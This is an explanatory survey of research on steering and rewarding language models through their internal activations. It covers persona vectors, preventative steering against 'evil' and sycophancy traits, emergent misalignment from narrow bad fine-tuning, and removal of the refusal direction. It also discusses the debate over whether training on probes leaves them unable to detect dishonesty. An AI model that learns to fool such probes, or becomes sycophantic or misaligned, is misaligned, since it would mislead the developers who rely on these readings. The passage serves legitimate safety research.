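In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model answers questions with instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it, and a second model discards the answers that don't fit. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can start from a plain-language description of the trait.

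Chen and colleagues used the vectors to flag training examples that score high for a trait, since these are likely to teach it. They also used the vectors for preventative steering, which is meant to stop a model from learning a trait. The developer adds the trait's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

Suppose a model starts with an "evil" reading of 0, and matching a set of malicious replies requires a reading of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 4. If the added vector supplies 4, the weights don't need to change. If it supplies 6, training pushes the weights' contribution towards −2 to compensate, and the model keeps that −2 after the vector is removed.

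*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ordinary fine-tuning on malicious replies raised the model's "evil" reading by 5.7. With preventative steering, the reading ended 7.0 below where it started.

Preventative steering also made the model's answers less evil, but didn't eliminate the trait. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. With the most malicious training data, the score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after preventative steering. With milder data, it fell from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length removed only about 2 per cent of the trait, and a sycophancy vector about 5 per cent, so the choice of direction mattered. Many of the steering studies described earlier had no such control.

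Inoculation prompting is a simpler alternative that doesn't require locating the concept. The developer asks for the trait in words during training, then drops the request afterward. It did about as well as preventative steering on Qwen's most malicious data (31.6) and far better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it scored 0.9 against 55.8. Preventative steering was better at removing a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues took a model they had made evil and continued training it on the same data, preventative steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did. With their usual version of inoculation prompting, the score was within one point of ordinary training's.

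### How much of the trait the direction accounts for

Although the example with readings of 4 and 6 suggests otherwise, the vector does not seem to stand for the whole trait. If it did, the best strength would be the one that makes the training data easiest to predict, because the model would have nothing left to learn. Grant and colleagues found that prediction was best at a strength of 0.75, but a model trained at strength 1 still scored 63.3 for evil, and it took a strength of 9 to lower the score to 2.8. The defence seems to depend on training counteracting a vector that is too strong.

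They also interfered with training without adding a vector, by changing the part of the gradient that lay along the "evil" direction at every layer. Forcing this part to push away from evil kept the evil score at 0.5 after a round of training on malicious data, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing it towards evil gave a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, although it badly damaged the answers' coherence. When they deleted this part of the gradient, the score was still 89.6. The direction can evidently influence whether a model becomes evil, but the model can learn to be evil without any training signal along it.

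Blocking a trait can also block other learning. When Grant and colleagues put all the malicious replies in capital letters, the ordinarily trained model wrote 99.4 per cent of its text in capitals, while the steered model wrote 50.8 per cent. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour, but also most of the capitals.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets and compared several defences. The first results column below gives the average share of misaligned answers across the four datasets. The second shows how well the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, which it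 couldn't do beforehand. For the third, they used reinforcement learning to train a smaller Qwen model on maths problems, 66.3 per cent of which it could already solve.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers (%) | Faroese questions right (%) | Maths problems right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| Adding the "evil" vector | 0.8 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
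| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Mixing in 5 per cent ordinary data | 1.0 | 40.3 | 91.3 |

The "evil" vector was the best defence and did not harm the Faroese task, but in reinforcement learning it stopped the model from learning any maths, even when applied at a fifth of the strength. This is probably because the model learns from answers it writes itself in reinforcement learning, so the vector corrupts those answers as well as the model's activations.

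Mixing in ordinary data did nearly as well without using a concept direction. For the first two columns, Kaczér and colleagues picked examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, leaving out refusals. For the maths, they selected examples at random. Most of the results come from single runs, so small differences between the defences mean little.

Emergent misalignment is also a less dependable test than it first appeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It also cites a study in which three defences used in practice reduced misalignment, but particular triggers, including harmless prompts, could still produce some of it. A model that answers 24 test questions well may therefore still have the trait.

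### Removing a direction while the model learns

Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The method removes a chosen direction from the model's activations during fine-tuning. The aim is to change how the model generalises while leaving the training data unchanged.

The clerk's ambiguous examples show why this could work. Suppose the clerk rates each crew as

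w₁ × (priority under the Charter) + w₂ × (cheapness),

with both weights starting at zero. In every training example the Charter's crew is also the cheapest, so ordinary training raises both weights. But each step changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies. If the developer holds the cheapness reading at zero, w₂ never changes and w₁ has to do all the work. After training, the developer stops the ablation and the clerk can notice prices again, but prices have no weight in its choices.

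This would resolve the ambiguity without any examples in which the motives conflict. The developer still has to know that price is the rival motive and find a direction that captures all of it. If the network also represents price somewhere else, training can make it rely on that representation. Grant and colleagues tried deleting the "evil" part of the gradient, and it failed. That is a reason for caution, but it was not a test of CAFT, because the activations still contained the direction.

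*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a gentler method based on SAE features. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model until it is misaligned and looks for features whose activity has shifted on 44 test prompts. The developer then steers with each candidate and keeps those that can induce misalignment in the original model and repair it in the misaligned one. Finally, the developer repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, adding a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction. The model can still use the features as much as it did before. Choosing features by intervention is much safer than choosing them by name, given how the "unsafe and risky code" feature behaved in Claude.

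### Rewarding a reading

A developer who wants more of a concept can include its reading in the reward:

reward = task reward + λ × concept reading.

The number λ sets how much the reading counts, and a negative λ discourages the concept. Suppose one reply has a task reward of 1.0 and an honesty reading of 0.2, and another has 0.8 and 0.9. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1.10 and 1.25, so the second reply gets the higher total even though the first is better for the task.

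Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result to work out what this does to a model. Developers usually penalise a model for departing from its starting point, and β is the size of that penalty. The best possible outcome of training then gives each reply a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward/β).

If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 0.5, then with the task reward alone, the odds of the second reply against the first would be exp(−0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.67. Adding the honesty reading raises the odds to exp(0.15/0.5) ≈ 1.35, about twice as high.

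The formula specifies which replies become more likely, but not what changes inside the model. A higher average reading could come from any of three changes. Training can move the activation so that only the score rises. It can strengthen the concept, so that the model's choices depend on it more. Or it can improve the behaviour, perhaps by a route that has little to do with the concept. Only the last two are useful, but optimising against a reading can make it uninformative, so the developer can't use it to tell which change occurred.

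Ablation can show whether training changed how much the model depends on the honesty direction. If removing the direction lowered honest answering by 10 points before training and by 30 points afterwards, the model would have come to depend on it more. To check the behaviour, the developer needs tests of honesty that don't use the reading of that direction.

Grant and colleagues' results show that a reading can mislead even when training does not reward it. After preventative steering, the model had a lower "evil" reading than the original model, yet it scored 33.3 for evil. Anyone relying on the reading would have thought that fine-tuning had made the model less evil.

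Conversely, a model can largely recover a behaviour without recovering the direction that was removed to suppress it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to remove the direction for refusal and then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. On average, fine-tuning reversed 69 per cent of the edit's effect on behaviour but restored only 0.4 per cent of what the edit had removed. Under a form of training by reward, the edit lost only 2 per cent of its effect.

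A direction may survive further training better if nobody trains against it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to 79.4 per cent, so the direction still worked after fine-tuning.

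### Rewarding Gemma for correcting its mistakes

The fullest test of using a reading of a model's internals as a reward comes from Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026). In *Features as Rewards*, they trained Gemma 3 12B to correct false claims in its own long answers. They work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, as do many of the people who wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training* and *Shifting the Gradient*.

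Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. Prasad and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and predict those labels. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma could maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error. Prasad and colleagues used their output as a reward, multiplying it by scores for legibility and staying on topic rather than adding it to a task reward, so an unreadable correction received almost no reward even if a probe rated it highly.

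The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 points of that reduction came from the changed weights. Inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The complete system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Adding the same probes and inserted corrections to the original model reduced false claims by about 31 per cent.

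Side effects were small. Gemma's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent, and nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. Gemma made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't improved by saying less. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

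The probes also detected information that Gemma didn't report. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 256 attempted corrections, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma rated its own attempts in words. This is a good reason to read activations, at least where someone can supply accurate labels. The result isn't evidence that training gave a concept of truth more influence over Gemma, because nobody ablated such a concept before and after training.

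### What happens when concepts overlap

Bhalla and colleagues studied ordinary preference data, in which each example pairs a preferred reply with a rejected one. To predict what a model would learn from the data, they first measured how much more active each group of related SAE features was in the preferred replies. These differences closely predicted how Llama 3.1 8B changed after training (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect). The method also found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse such requests less often.

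They then corrected the reward by subtracting λ times the reading for an unwanted concept, or adding it for a wanted one. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only this method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. They could make a model more playful in the same way, but its general ability fell roughly linearly as λ rose.

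Sycophancy barely changed. Raising λ brought it back only to about its level before preference training, and the highest values of λ damaged general ability. Bhalla and colleagues think the data contained too few examples of sycophancy.

Their formatting experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to reward honesty. Correcting for one habit, such as bold type, also reduced others, such as emoji and tables, because a probe trained on bold type detected decorated text in general. SAE features were more selective but had a weaker effect. If an honesty direction partly represents bluntness, a reward built on it will make the model blunter, and preference data is unlikely to separate honesty from bluntness.

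Some ways of using a direction in training can also damage it. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by steering the model during training, the refusal direction had less effect on the finished model than before training. The direction remained more usable when the reward included a reading of it instead.

### Whether to train on the readings at all

Critics call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique", a name that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Their best argument is that developers have few ways to check whether a capable model is honest, and training on a probe removes one of them. After that training, developers should expect a good reading from the probe whether or not the model is honest, so they could no longer rely on it to detect a failure.

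Keeping a second probe in reserve might not be enough. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a critic predicted that training by reward would make other probes unreliable along with the one it used. Astral Codex Ten says concepts are so entangled that suppressing 90 per cent of one could damage others enough to make the model useless, and that the remaining 10 per cent might still matter.

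Neel Nanda's February 2026 post defends research on the technique without claiming that developers should use it. He thinks it could plausibly be very helpful for safety, and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees little immediate risk because the technique would be awkward to fit into how companies now train their largest models.

The strongest argument for using a located concept in training is that developers who leave internals alone still have to rely on a proxy, usually raters' approval. A reading of what the model represents might be harder to satisfy by accident. Goodfire's *Intentional design* goes further and proposes using interpretability throughout training to predict what each piece of data would teach the model, and to change that where necessary. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its data-auditing results do support the part about prediction.

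A reply to the critic on Nanda's post pointed out that a reward model is already much like a probe, since it usually reads a score from a network's final activations. Developers have trained on such scores for years without making models impossible to interpret. But an ordinary reward model is a separate network that reads the finished text, so the model being trained can affect the reward model's activations only by writing something different. The comparison therefore supports taking readings from a separate, fixed network much more than from the network being trained.

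Prasad and colleagues did this. During training, their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Afterwards, they tried the same probes on the trained model's own activations, and the probes were just as good at choosing successful corrections. They checked only one run, after 360 training steps, and that run also used separate scores to keep the text natural. They accept that more training could make the probes less reliable.

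*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggests protecting the concept through the system's design. If a system learns its beliefs by prediction, and the reward can't directly alter them, then rewarding the system based on a reading of those beliefs is less likely to distort what they represent. Byrnes's plan assumed such a system, but current language models don't separate beliefs from reward in this way.

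*The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review from July 2026, likewise argues that the danger depends on the conditions, and that training on probes is better than training on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to ...* proposes asking developers why they expect the features they read to withstand training better than the misbehaviour does. Its author expects almost none of them to have an answer.

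Prasad and colleagues had partial safeguards for false claims. The reading came from a network that training couldn't change, and a grader with a search engine could check the results, although the same grader had supplied the labels. The first safeguard could also be used for honesty, but the second would be much less useful, because a search engine can help establish whether a claim is true, such as whether an earthworm survives being cut in half, but not whether the model believed it.
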